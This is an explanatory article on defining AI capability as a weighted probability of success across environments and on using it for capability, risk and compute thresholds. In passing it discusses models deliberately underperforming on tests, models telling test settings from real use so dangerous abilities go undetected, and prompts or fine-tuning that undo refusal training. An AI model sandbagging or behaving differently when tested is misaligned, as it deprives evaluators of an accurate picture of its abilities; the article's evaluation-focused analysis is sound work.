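# Defining AI capability as the probability of achieving a goal across environments, and using it to set danger thresholds

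## The definition and its parts

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what the system can do, as distinct from what it usually does or what its makers want it to do. Developers measure capability to compare models, and in recent years many have also tied safety measures to it. They state in advance which dangerous abilities would require them to guard a model more closely, then test new models for those abilities. Both uses need a definition of "can do". The yes-or-no sense of ordinary speech suits AI systems badly because their behaviour is partly random, so the same model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

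In a 2026 test, the UK government's AI Security Institute directed Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the company Anthropic, to take over a simulated corporate network that the institute had built. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and the news site The Decoder reports that a later version did so in 6 of 10. Calling the model incapable of the attack seems wrong, because it has succeeded, but simply calling it capable claims too much, because the earlier version would probably have failed on any given attempt. The institute qualifies its own conclusion, calling the model capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks to which it already has access and declining to say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

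### The formula

A probability keeps the information that a yes or no throws away. On the probabilistic definition, a system's capability with respect to a goal is the probability that it achieves the goal, averaged over a set of environments. An environment is everything outside the system that affects whether it reaches the goal: the task, the tools, the starting state, the permissions and any opponent. A run, or attempt, is one complete try, from the starting state to success, failure or the end of the budget, and the success criterion is the rule that decides whether a run achieved the goal. In symbols:

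C(π; w) = Σ w(e) p_e(π)

Here π is the system and e is an environment. The success probability p_e(π) is the chance that π meets the success criterion in one run in e. The weight w(e) is how much e counts; the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. C(π; w) is the sum (Σ) of weight times success probability over all environments. It is the system's weighted average probability of success, a number between 0 and 1.

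The idea predates the systems people now apply it to. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains some seventy definitions. One, by J. S. Albus, defines appropriate action as whatever raises the probability of success. Legg and Hutter's own definition measures intelligence by "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) gives the weighted sum as the usual way to express average performance over a set of problems. That sum uses an expected score where C(π; w) uses a probability. If a run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected score is the success probability and the two formulas are the same. "Adaptive reach", from *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026), comes closest to the definition above. It is the probability that a system reaches the relevant goal in an environment,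 averaged over a reference distribution of environments. Djordjevic adds that the goal is a parameter that somebody has to supply.

Suppose a model attacks three networks. Its probability of success is 0.9 against one that runs old software with known holes, 0.5 against one that is up to date, and 0.1 against one that a security team is watching. With equal weights, its average success is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.5. Now suppose that most of the networks worth worrying about have security teams, so the weights become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The average falls to 0.09 + 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.22, even though the model's chance against each network hasn't changed.

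Some researchers would for that reason refuse to call the number a capability. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) separates performance, which is how well a system does on a particular test, from capability, a hidden factor that causes differences in test results. If a tester swaps easy mazes for hard ones, performance falls, but "maze solving ability" should not change. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) likewise describes a capability as a latent property that explains and predicts success across tasks. By that standard C(π; w) measures performance, as its drop from 0.5 to 0.22 shows. The objection is a good one when the purpose is to understand a system or predict how it will do on untried tasks. It seems weaker when the purpose is to decide on safeguards. The harm a model can do depends on the networks it will actually meet, so an estimate of hidden ability is useful here only after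 someone converts it back into success probabilities and decides how much each network counts.

### What the formula leaves open

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim of general intelligence is undefined unless the person making it specifies a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. The same holds for a claim about a single dangerous ability. Reporting a value of C(π; w) requires at least six choices, and the institute's network test, "The Last Ones", illustrates them.

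- The goal comes first, and with it the success criterion. As *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the test, the objective is to take sensitive data out of a protected internal database at the end of a chain of 32 steps. The steps fall into 9 milestones, which are intermediate stages that an evaluator can test separately. A criterion that gives credit for milestones and a criterion that accepts only the stolen data can produce very different numbers from the same runs.
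- Somebody has to choose the environments. The test uses one network. It has no active defenders, and the model pays no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.
- Each environment needs a weight. Testing a single network amounts to giving it a weight of 1 and every other network in the world a weight of 0.
- Elicitation is the work of bringing out the best performance a model can give, through prompts, tools, fine-tuning (extra training for a purpose) and computing budget. The evaluators gave the models a standard agent program, a kit of hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. The AI Security Institute expects that a larger budget would have raised the results further. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a change of elicitation on some tasks made much more difference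 than a change of model version.
- The number of attempts matters because p_e(π) describes one run. An attacker who can try again conducts a campaign, a series of attempts at the same goal of which one success is enough. Against the guarded network in the example, where one run succeeds with probability 0.1, two independent runs give 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.
- The last choice is how to combine the results from different environments.

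Averaging across environments is only a convention. Hernández-Orallo also considers the minimum and the maximum, which for the three networks are 0.1 and 0.9, whatever the weights. He notes that the minimum gives better protection against a system that scores well on many easy problems but badly on difficult ones. Its drawback is that one unusual environment can determine the result. Majumdar's compromise, in the present notation, is the highest level of success that the system reaches in environments carrying at least 1 − δ of the total weight, where δ is a small share that the evaluator agrees to ignore. With equal weights on the three networks and δ = 0.4, the evaluator can ignore the guarded network, and the result is 0.5. With δ = 0.2, the evaluator cannot ignore any network, and the result falls to 0.1. The compromise therefore adds a seventh choice, the size of δ.

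C(π; w) describes what happens when a system tries, but leaves out propensity, which is how often the system does something in ordinary use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that showing a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed. A success probability measures reliability because it is estimated from many runs, whereas a single demonstration establishes only that the probability is above zero. But it doesn't indicate when the system will make an attempt. This hardly matters for a model that criminals instruct to attack a network, because the criminals supply the intention, but it matters a great deal for a model that might start an attack unasked.

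### Three kinds of threshold

People set a cut-off to turn a probability into a decision. For research purposes, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as feasible for a model once the success probability exceeds a fixed margin, and as beyond the model when the probability is negligible. The cut-offs in safety policies have practical consequences.

A capability threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reaching a threshold means that risk has risen meaningfully under the existing safeguards and that the company must upgrade them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. As a model approaches a threshold, the policies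 usually call for tighter protection of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and restrictions on what users can get it to do. Many also commit the company to halting deployment or development if its protections fall short. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use.

Test scores provide the link to the formula. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's method. The developer identifies the level of capability at which misuse could occur, maps it to a score on a set of tests, and runs the tests. A low score supports what the paper calls an inability case, an argument that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. This argument depends on how accurately the developer has mapped the capability to a score.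 A low score is weak evidence if the tests leave out environments in which the model would do well, or if the testers elicit the model's abilities poorly.

A risk threshold is a limit on the acceptable probability and severity of harm. Other industries have used such limits for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An equivalent for AI might be that a model must not raise the probability of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

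Why a capability figure falls short of a risk figure is clearest from the model in Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each kind of attack they multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

Average success can supply at most the middle term, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and only if the weights match the targets attackers actually choose. Suppose this probability is 0.5 and each success costs a million dollars. The expected harm is then 10 million dollars a year with twenty attempts and 10 billion with twenty thousand. Anterola and colleagues subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI, then scale the result by how the developer releases the model, since a model that anyone can download and alter creates more risk than one available only to vetted customers.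 Two companies with equally capable models could therefore face very different risks.

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order set a reporting requirement at 10^26. A regulator can apply such a rule before the model exists, because the developer knows roughly how much computation the training will take. But training compute predicts capability imperfectly, and it predicts risk even less well.

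Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds as a first filter for models that deserve scrutiny, and capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards. They think risk is in principle the right basis for the decision, but that estimates of it are too unreliable to use alone. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and then rely mainly on those capability thresholds from day to day. One of their reasons for setting risk thresholds in advance is that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. This reason applies equally to capability thresholds.

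### Two readings of success

In the formula a success is a success, whether the system has repaired a database or robbed it. For safety the two cases run in opposite directions. When the task is useful, failure is the harm. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. When the task is dangerous, success is the harm, as when a hacker uses a model against critical infrastructure. The division matches two of the three risk categories of Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts: malfunctions and malicious use. (Their remaining category covers effects on society at large, such as those on the labour market.)

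The rare environments that deserve attention are therefore those where a model does worst at a useful task or best at a dangerous one. If the earlier probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 describe an agent that keeps three power grids running, the average of 0.5 understates the risk to the grid where it nearly always fails. For an attacker with the same probabilities, the average understates the risk to the owner of the unpatched network, where the attack succeeds with probability 0.9. Evaluators use the term "tail" for the rare environments or runs with the most extreme outcomes, which contribute little to an average. A model that can break into only one network in a thousand, but succeeds there every time, has an average success of 0.001 under equal weights. The cautious way to combine results is to take the minimum for a useful task and the maximum for a dangerous one. Majumdar's compromise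 guards against unusually low performance, so it suits a useful task as it stands. For a dangerous task, an evaluator would have to reverse it and disregard a small share of the environments where the model does best.

The harm from a measurement error also depends on whether the task is useful or dangerous. Poor elicitation makes a system look less able than it is. If the task is useful, the developer may hold back a product that would have worked, which costs money but seldom endangers anyone. If the task is dangerous, the developer may conclude that a model is below a capability threshold it has already crossed. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Overestimates do harm when the task is useful, because a hospital or a grid operator may trust a system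 that fails in conditions the tests left out. In the same report, they call current capabilities "jagged" because leading systems manage some difficult tasks but fail at some simpler ones, so test designers cannot rely on intuition to predict where systems will fail.

An evaluator also cannot always decide in advance which reading applies. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the engineer who wants to repair them and the intruder who wants to exploit them, and a model that helps chemists design medicines may help someone else design a poison. The same success probability matters to both users, but the engineer wants it to be high in every environment, including the most difficult, while the intruder needs it to be high in only one.

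## Which environments count, and with what weight

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) tries to avoid choosing among environments by including every one that a computer could simulate. It turns their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula of the same form as C(π; w). A mathematical rule sets the weights, and Legg and Hutter hoped this would keep the result from depending on the habits of any particular culture or species.

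### The Legg-Hutter measure

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, a system and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the system replies with an action. The reward stands in for a stated goal, because a tester cannot explain a goal to a machine that lacks language but can reward the right behaviour, as a trainer does with a dog. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the system guesses the number of heads, earning 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. A system that keeps count can learn this by trial, and can also notice if the coins are biased.

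Rewards could add up without limit over a long game, so Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V_e(π), the total reward that system π can expect in environment e, then lies between 0 and 1. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, V_e(π) equals p_e(π), the probability that π reaches it.

There are infinitely many such environments, so giving each the same positive weight would make the total weight infinite. Legg and Hutter instead give simpler environments more weight. They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58. 10 is the correct answer on an intelligence test because the rule behind it is simpler. A measure that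 gives simple environments more weight favours systems that also prefer simpler rules.

To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with K = 10 has weight 2^(−10), or 1/1,024, and one with K = 20 has a weight of about one in a million. The complete measure is

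Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(e)) V_e(π)

This is the average from the previous section with expected reward in place of success probability and weights w(e) = 2^(−K(e)), except that these weights add up to at most 1.

In simple cases, the measure ranks agents as one would expect. Deep Blue, IBM's world-champion-level chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude learner, which keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, scores higher because it can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

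No one can compute Υ exactly, because finding K(e) requires ruling out every program shorter than the best one found so far. Some of those programs will still be running, and no general method can determine whether a running program will ever stop. Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, which is useful even though no one can check a sequence for every possible regularity.

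For dangerous capabilities, the bias towards simplicity is arguably a bigger problem than computability. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet performance in those at or below 100 almost completely determines the score. At K = 100, an environment's weight is about 8 × 10^(−31). A simulated company network, with its machines, accounts and software, surely takes far more than 100 bits to describe, so a system's chance of robbing it has practically no effect on Υ. Complexity also differs from difficulty, which needs its own scale. Legg and Hutter imagine a complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the system does, so even a system that does nothing succeeds in it.

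### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, the language is a "reference machine", a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). Any universal machine can imitate any other with the help of a translation program, so switching machines changes K by no more than the length of that program, which is the same for every object. People usually cite this limit to argue that the choice of machine hardly matters. Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the reference machine can still alter which of two systems scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems and simple machines.

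Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can change a system's score. For any deterministic system, including AIXI, there is an environment in which its first action leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever, and every other first action leads to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever. There is also a reference machine on which this environment has such a short program that it receives a weight of 0.999, while all other environments keep a thousandth of their old weights. On that machine, the system scores at most 0.001, and any system that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

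The usual defence fails here because a constant number of bits in K becomes a constant factor in the weights. Cutting a weight to a thousandth is equivalent to adding about 10 bits to the program. Ten bits are trivial when measuring the complexity of a trillion-digit string, and the change is the same for every ordinary environment, but a factor of a thousand in the weights is enough to reverse the ranking.

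With a related construction, Leike and Hutter prove that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitably chosen machine. In their construction, any departure from the policy is expected to lead to "hell", a state with no further reward. If AIXI starts with the corresponding beliefs, it follows the policy to avoid this penalty and so never discovers whether the penalty is real. A system that only predicts a sequence is safer, because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicts and can correct its mistakes. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", a conclusion that carries some extra weight because Hutter helped to invent the measure.

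One way to rank systems without weights is to place one above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter also show that no policy meets this standard against another across all computable environments, because for any two policies that behave differently, someone can build an environment that rewards the first and punishes the second. A policy can meet it on a short list of environments. For example, a system that succeeds with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 ranks above one with 0.5 and 0.4 under any weights. But the ranking then depends on which environments are on the list, as it would otherwise have depended on the weights.

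Defenders of the measure can reply that the rigged machines are unnatural. Leike and Hutter agree, and hope their examples will help others find a natural machine. The search has not gone well. They describe Markus Müller's attempt to find a preferred set of machines by studying how easily each can simulate the others, which failed because the stable distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another proposal admits only machines that need short translation programs to and from an agreed standard machine, but somebody still has to choose that standard.

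Another reply is that a sufficiently capable system would do well on any machine. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) say this of AIXI, provided it can train on sample environments before the test. It needs this training because even the most capable system can fail in an environment where a wrong first move permanently rules out success. But nobody can build AIXI, and Legg and Veness accept that the choice of machine matters for more limited systems, which include every system an evaluator will test.

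Their own contribution was a version that a computer can run, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ. They generate a program bit by bit at random until it reaches its end. A program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so short programs appear more often, and a plain average over the sample takes care of the weighting:

estimated Υ(π) = (1/N) Σ (reward earned in sampled environment i)

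Here N is the number of programs in the sample. Legg and Veness wrote the programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction that produces random values. They avoid the halting problem by allowing 1,000 steps of computation per turn and discarding any program that exceeds this limit. About 90% of programs stay within it. They also run each program a second time with its rewards reversed, so a system that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

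AIQ addresses the computability problem but does not settle which machine to use. Legg and Veness observe that a machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would favour systems that are good with lists, while one resembling Prolog, a language built around logical rules, would favour systems that are good at logic. They also suggest a machine that simulates the real world, so that each challenge is as probable in the test as it is in life, but they judge this far harder to build and use a simple machine instead. The suggestion is sensible, but it means giving up on deriving the weights from mathematics alone, because somebody would have to find out how often each challenge occurs and decide which part of life to count.

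### How weights reverse a ranking

The same problem appears with only two environments and no Turing machines. System A succeeds with probability 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second. System B succeeds with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4.

| Weights on the two environments | Average success of A | Average success of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | A |
| 0.43 and 0.57 (approximately) | 0.44 | 0.44 | tie |
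| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.42 | B |

If w is the weight on the first environment, A's average is 0.1 + 0.8w and B's is 0.4 + 0.1w. The two are equal when w = 3/7, or about 0.43. Anyone who gives the first environment more weight than that should rank A higher. Further testing won't settle a disagreement about w, since the testers already know all four probabilities.

The weights also affect decisions about a single system. If a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model whose average success at some attack exceeds 0.3, A needs them under equal weights but not under weights of 0.2 and 0.8. A developer who wants to avoid the expense therefore has a reason to prefer the second set, and an outsider who sees only the average cannot tell that the safeguard decision depended on the weights.

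"Adaptive reach", the 2026 proposal by Djordjevic, at least makes the dependence visible. Its formula is

A(π; μ) = E_{e∼μ}[S_e(π)]

which is C(π; w) in other symbols: S_e(π) is p_e(π), μ is the reference distribution that supplies the weights, and E is the average over environments drawn from it. Legg and Hutter fix the distribution once for everybody, subject to the choice of machine, whereas Djordjevic leaves it as something that each user has to state.

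A toy calculation in the paper illustrates this. One simulated agent has learned the rule that determines the right action, and another has memorised a table of every situation it met in training. Both are always right in those situations. Djordjevic then estimates their reach over 1,000 environments that differ in how much irrelevant detail accompanies the useful signal. The agent with the rule scores 1.00 and the agent with the table 0.54. They tie if the training situations carry all the weight, but the agent with the rule scores higher when the distribution is wider. The calculation is too small to support any claim about real AI systems, and the proposal offers no method for choosing μ. The proposal's benefit is more honest reporting, which is modest but would have exposed the manoeuvre with the 0.3 threshold.

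### Success relative to the best achievable

Averages also mix two causes of failure. A system may score 0.1 because it is weak, or because nothing could score higher. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, a paper whose conference version is titled *General agents need world models*, separate the two by comparing a system with the best achievable policy. Write p_e* for the highest success probability that any policy could reach in environment e. Their standard is

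p_e(π) ≥ (1 − δ) p_e*

where δ is the system's failure rate relative to the best. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. Suppose that the best possible robot would manage one or the other with probability 0.6. A robot that manages it with probability 0.54 then has a δ of 0.1, even though it fails nearly half the time.

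Richens and colleagues prove that a system that meets this standard for a sufficiently varied set of goals, each requiring several steps in order, must have learned an accurate model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. In the proof, the system repeatedly chooses between two incompatible goals. Because it does nearly as well as possible, its choice shows which goal is more achievable, and an observer can use enough of these choices to estimate the probabilities that govern the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to systems that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half, and to environments that the system can observe only in part. The first extension matters for language models, because their outputs are partly random, and the second matters for an intruder, who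 sees only some of a network.

The standard needs no weights as long as the system must meet it for every goal in the set, but this requirement treats an agent that fails on some goals the same as one that always fails. Richens and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every amount of training and every goal length they tested, the agent failed completely on some goals, with a δ of 1, although its average δ could be as low as 0.04. They therefore relaxed the requirement to a low average δ, and found that they could still recover a good model of the environment. But averaging over goals requires choosing how much weight to give each one.

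Relative success has a more serious defect for setting danger thresholds. Suppose the best possible attack on a well-defended network succeeds with probability 0.02, and a model achieves 0.02. Its relative success is 1. Against a poorly defended network where the best attack always works, the same model achieves 0.5, so its relative success is 0.5. A threshold on relative success would therefore rate the model as more dangerous to the network that is nearly safe. The owner of a network wants to know the probability that an attack will succeed, and that probability doesn't depend on how the model compares with a perfect attacker.

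The comparison does help with forecasting, because it shows that a better model could not do more damage to the well-defended network but could double its success against the other. But p_e* is known only in small artificial environments. For a real company's network, an evaluator would have to substitute the best result so far from human experts or other models. If the true maximum is higher, as it may well be, the system will look closer to it than it is.

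### Three practical sources of weights

Evaluators of real systems need a more concrete source of weights than Kolmogorov complexity. They can base the weights on expected deployment, the composition of a benchmark, or a threat model.

Weighting by **expected deployment** gives each environment a weight equal to its share of actual use. If 30% of a model's users ask it to repair software, software repair gets a weight of 0.3. This average is the most useful one for a customer because it predicts how often the product will work in ordinary use. It is also the natural choice for useful tasks whose failures are all about equally serious.

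Weighting environments by how often they occur in actual use is a poor choice for dangerous capabilities. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attempt to break into a network. If a new model always succeeds at such requests where the old one always failed, the average rises by 0.00001, which no evaluation would detect. Usage also shifts as models improve. Suppose an old model succeeds at 90% of routine jobs and 10% of hard ones, and users bring it nine routine jobs for every hard one. Its average is 0.82. Its successor succeeds at 95% of routine jobs and 50% of hard ones, so users start bringing it equal numbers of each, and the average falls to 0.725. A developer who tracked only this average would conclude that capability had fallen, although the new model is better at both kinds of job.

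**Equal weight per benchmark task.** A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and the usual score is the proportion that a model completes, which gives every task equal weight. Because everyone uses the same weights, outsiders can repeat the calculation and compare models from different companies or years. The score supports claims that one model has improved on another at these tasks, but it is weak evidence of how often either will succeed in other environments.

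Giving every task equal weight weights each kind of task by how many tasks of that kind the benchmark contains. A benchmark with 20 tasks like the first environment in the table and 80 like the second ranks B above A, while one with 50 of each ranks A above B. The designers may have chosen those numbers because one kind of task was easier to write. Giving each category equal weight instead puts A ahead if there are two categories, but splitting the second category into four changes the weights to 0.2 and 0.8 and puts B ahead again. Requiring short translation programs failed in much the same way, because it also moved the choice elsewhere instead of removing it.

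A **threat model** describes who might misuse a system, with what resources and against which targets. It suits capability thresholds better than either of the other sources because it can give most of the weight to a kind of attack that makes up a tiny fraction of ordinary use. Experts who disagree about a threat model, such as whether criminals would attack hospitals or banks, can also look for evidence, whereas no evidence bears on whether a benchmark should have 50 or 80 tasks of one kind.

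The evidence is often limited, however. Records of past attacks show what attackers could do before the model existed, and a new model may make it practical to attack targets that few people bothered with before. Attackers also shift towards targets where they succeed. In the earlier example of three networks, weights that favoured the guarded one gave an average of 0.22. Those weights are realistic only while attackers choose targets roughly in proportion to how common they are. Once attackers learn which networks are vulnerable, they will concentrate on the unpatched one, and the average rises to 0.9 if they can choose freely.

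If the weights include severity, so that a hospital counts for more than a shop, the sum no longer gives the probability that an attack will succeed. A reader can't tell whether a high value reflects likely attacks or unlikely but severe ones. The formula by Anterola and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping severity as a separate factor.

Since a threat model seldom justifies a single set of weights, it seems better to calculate average success over a range of them. For the two systems in the table, suppose that experts agree only that the first environment deserves a weight between 0.2 and 0.5. B's average success then lies between 0.42 and 0.45, and A's between 0.26 and 0.50. If the threshold is 0.4, B is above it at every weight in the range, so the experts don't need to narrow the range further. Whether A is above the threshold depends on the weight chosen. A developer who classifies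 A as below the threshold is basing a safety judgment on that choice, and should be able to defend it as carefully as the test results.

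## What counts as success, and what counts as trying

The calculations so far treated each success probability as known. An evaluator has to estimate it from test runs, and the share of runs that succeed can understate or overstate what the model can do. A model that scores zero on a hacking test may have refused to take part, misunderstood a badly written prompt, lacked a tool it needed or reached its computing limit. One that scores well may have seen the answers during training or been lucky.

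*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) illustrates both errors with an imaginary man, Kevin, who sorts Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If Kevin has the skill but does badly because the room is dark, an examiner would be wrong to conclude that he lacks it. He could also do well because he has memorised the correct label for every vase in the test, which wouldn't show that he can spot a forgery.

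A language model's test score can understate or overstate its ability. Asking a model to reason step by step raises its score on many tasks, although the model itself hasn't changed. Memorisation can inflate a score, and Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect. They also describe BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of logical inference mainly by using shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote questions on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

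### The conditional analysis

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin start from the old philosophical idea that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. They adapt this to AI by saying that a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. The background conditions are everything around the trained network, such as the prompt, the tools and the rule for choosing each next word. The condition about explanation replaces trying, so nobody has to decide whether a model has intentions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the same account.

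Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for whether a model is trying in this sense. The model's output should change when the tester changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something irrelevant.

Suppose a tester asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If the tester makes a relevant change, such as replacing 23 with 24, the answer should change to 58. If the tester makes an irrelevant change, such as asking for "the sum of 23 and 34", the answer should still be 57. A model that passes both checks counts as trying to add. Now suppose the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question. The model will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but it will also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so it fails the first check. If the instruction is instead to output a random number between 50 and 60, the model may produce 57 by luck, but it will probably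 produce something else when the tester rewords the question, so it fails the second check. In both cases the model is following an instruction that happens to produce the correct sum, so its success is not evidence that it can add.

An evaluator could apply the same test to a simulated network attack. If a model steals the protected data, the evaluator can move the data to another machine, then rename all the machines, and check after each change whether the attack still works. A model that goes to the old location has probably memorised a route. The evaluator would have to compare results rather than exact outputs, because a partly random model will hardly ever issue the same series of commands twice.

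Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test has limits. It cannot separate two abilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions, such as understanding a language and tracking very precisely which words go together. This distinction matters a good deal in philosophy but much less for safety, since the victim of a data theft loses the same data either way. The test also requires both relevant and irrelevant changes, but in translation almost any change to the input is relevant. It is also often unclear how much rewording would rule out a memorised answer. Behaviour alone never establishes which explanation is best, so an evaluator may need to examine the computation inside the model.

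The test could also mistake deliberate underperformance for a failed attempt, which bears directly on safety. Suppose a model always gives a sum that is one too high, such as 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34. Its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, so it passes both conditions, and the test classifies it as trying to add and failing. But a model that could add perfectly well might behave the same way if it was deliberately underperforming. "Adding correctly and then adding one" is surely the better explanation here, but an evaluator would have to think of it. That could be very hard on a complicated task, where wrong answers follow no such obvious pattern.

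Once a tester can identify when a model is trying, Harding and Sharadin would calculate reliability only from the outputs where it tried. Suppose a model receives 100 requests to break into test systems, refuses 80, attempts 20 and succeeds in 12. Its success rate is 12/100 = 0.12 across all requests and 12/20 = 0.6 among attempts. The second figure is closer to what the model can do. But if the model refused the most difficult requests, 0.6 overstates its chances on the full set, because discarding the refusals in effect changes the weights on the environments. Harding and Sharadin also warn against claims about a model that tries only on a narrow range of inputs.

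### The best result over a stated set of methods

The conditional analysis requires only that some suitable background conditions exist. Nobody can search all of them, so a measurement needs a list. Let H be a stated set of elicitation methods and B the largest computing budget the evaluator allows. The success probability then becomes

p_e(π; H, B) = max p_e(π, h, b), over all methods h in H and budgets b ≤ B

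where p_e(π, h, b) is the chance that the model succeeds in environment e with method h and budget b. The evaluator tries every combination and keeps the best. H must exclude prompts that give away the answer, like the instruction to output 57, which is where the behavioural test comes in.

Tools could belong to H or to the environment, e. A workable rule is to put whatever the person using the model can change in H, and whatever the target's owner or the company deploying the model controls in e. Under this rule, a hacking program that an intruder can download belongs to H, and a firewall on the target network belongs to e.

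The evaluator also has to decide whether to allow a different method in each environment. Suppose one prompt succeeds with probability 0.8 against network A and 0.2 against network B, and a second prompt does the reverse. With the networks weighted equally, either prompt alone averages 0.5, but an attacker who can tell which prompt suits which network averages 0.8. The formula as written assumes this more capable attacker, because it takes the maximum separately in each environment.

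The contents of H depend on who has the model. A customer who reaches it through a website can vary the prompt but cannot remove a filter that blocks harmful answers. Harding and Sharadin observe that if the filter were perfect, the system as a whole would lack the harmful ability, but the model inside it would still have it. A thief who copied the weights would get the model without the filter and could also fine-tune it. Under one company policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, evaluators should match their elicitation effort to the resources of the actors in each threat model. The reviewers gave the policy 75% on this criterion, partly because it did not state the assumed resources.

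Developers usually make models refuse requests by training them on human judgments of their answers. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly leaves the underlying ability intact while making the model much less likely to use it. Some prompts get around the training, and further fine-tuning easily undoes it. They regard a fine-tuned model as strictly a new one, but if a little fine-tuning produces a skill, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. They suggest that the amount of computation this fine-tuning takes could measure how hard a capability is to elicit.

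Their analysis runs into trouble with a model trained so well that no prompt could make it attempt hate speech. The model may still be one that would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that it can no longer produce hate speech. The version with H avoids this problem because the success probability over H is zero if no method in H produces an attempt. This leaves open whether H contains everything that a determined user could do.

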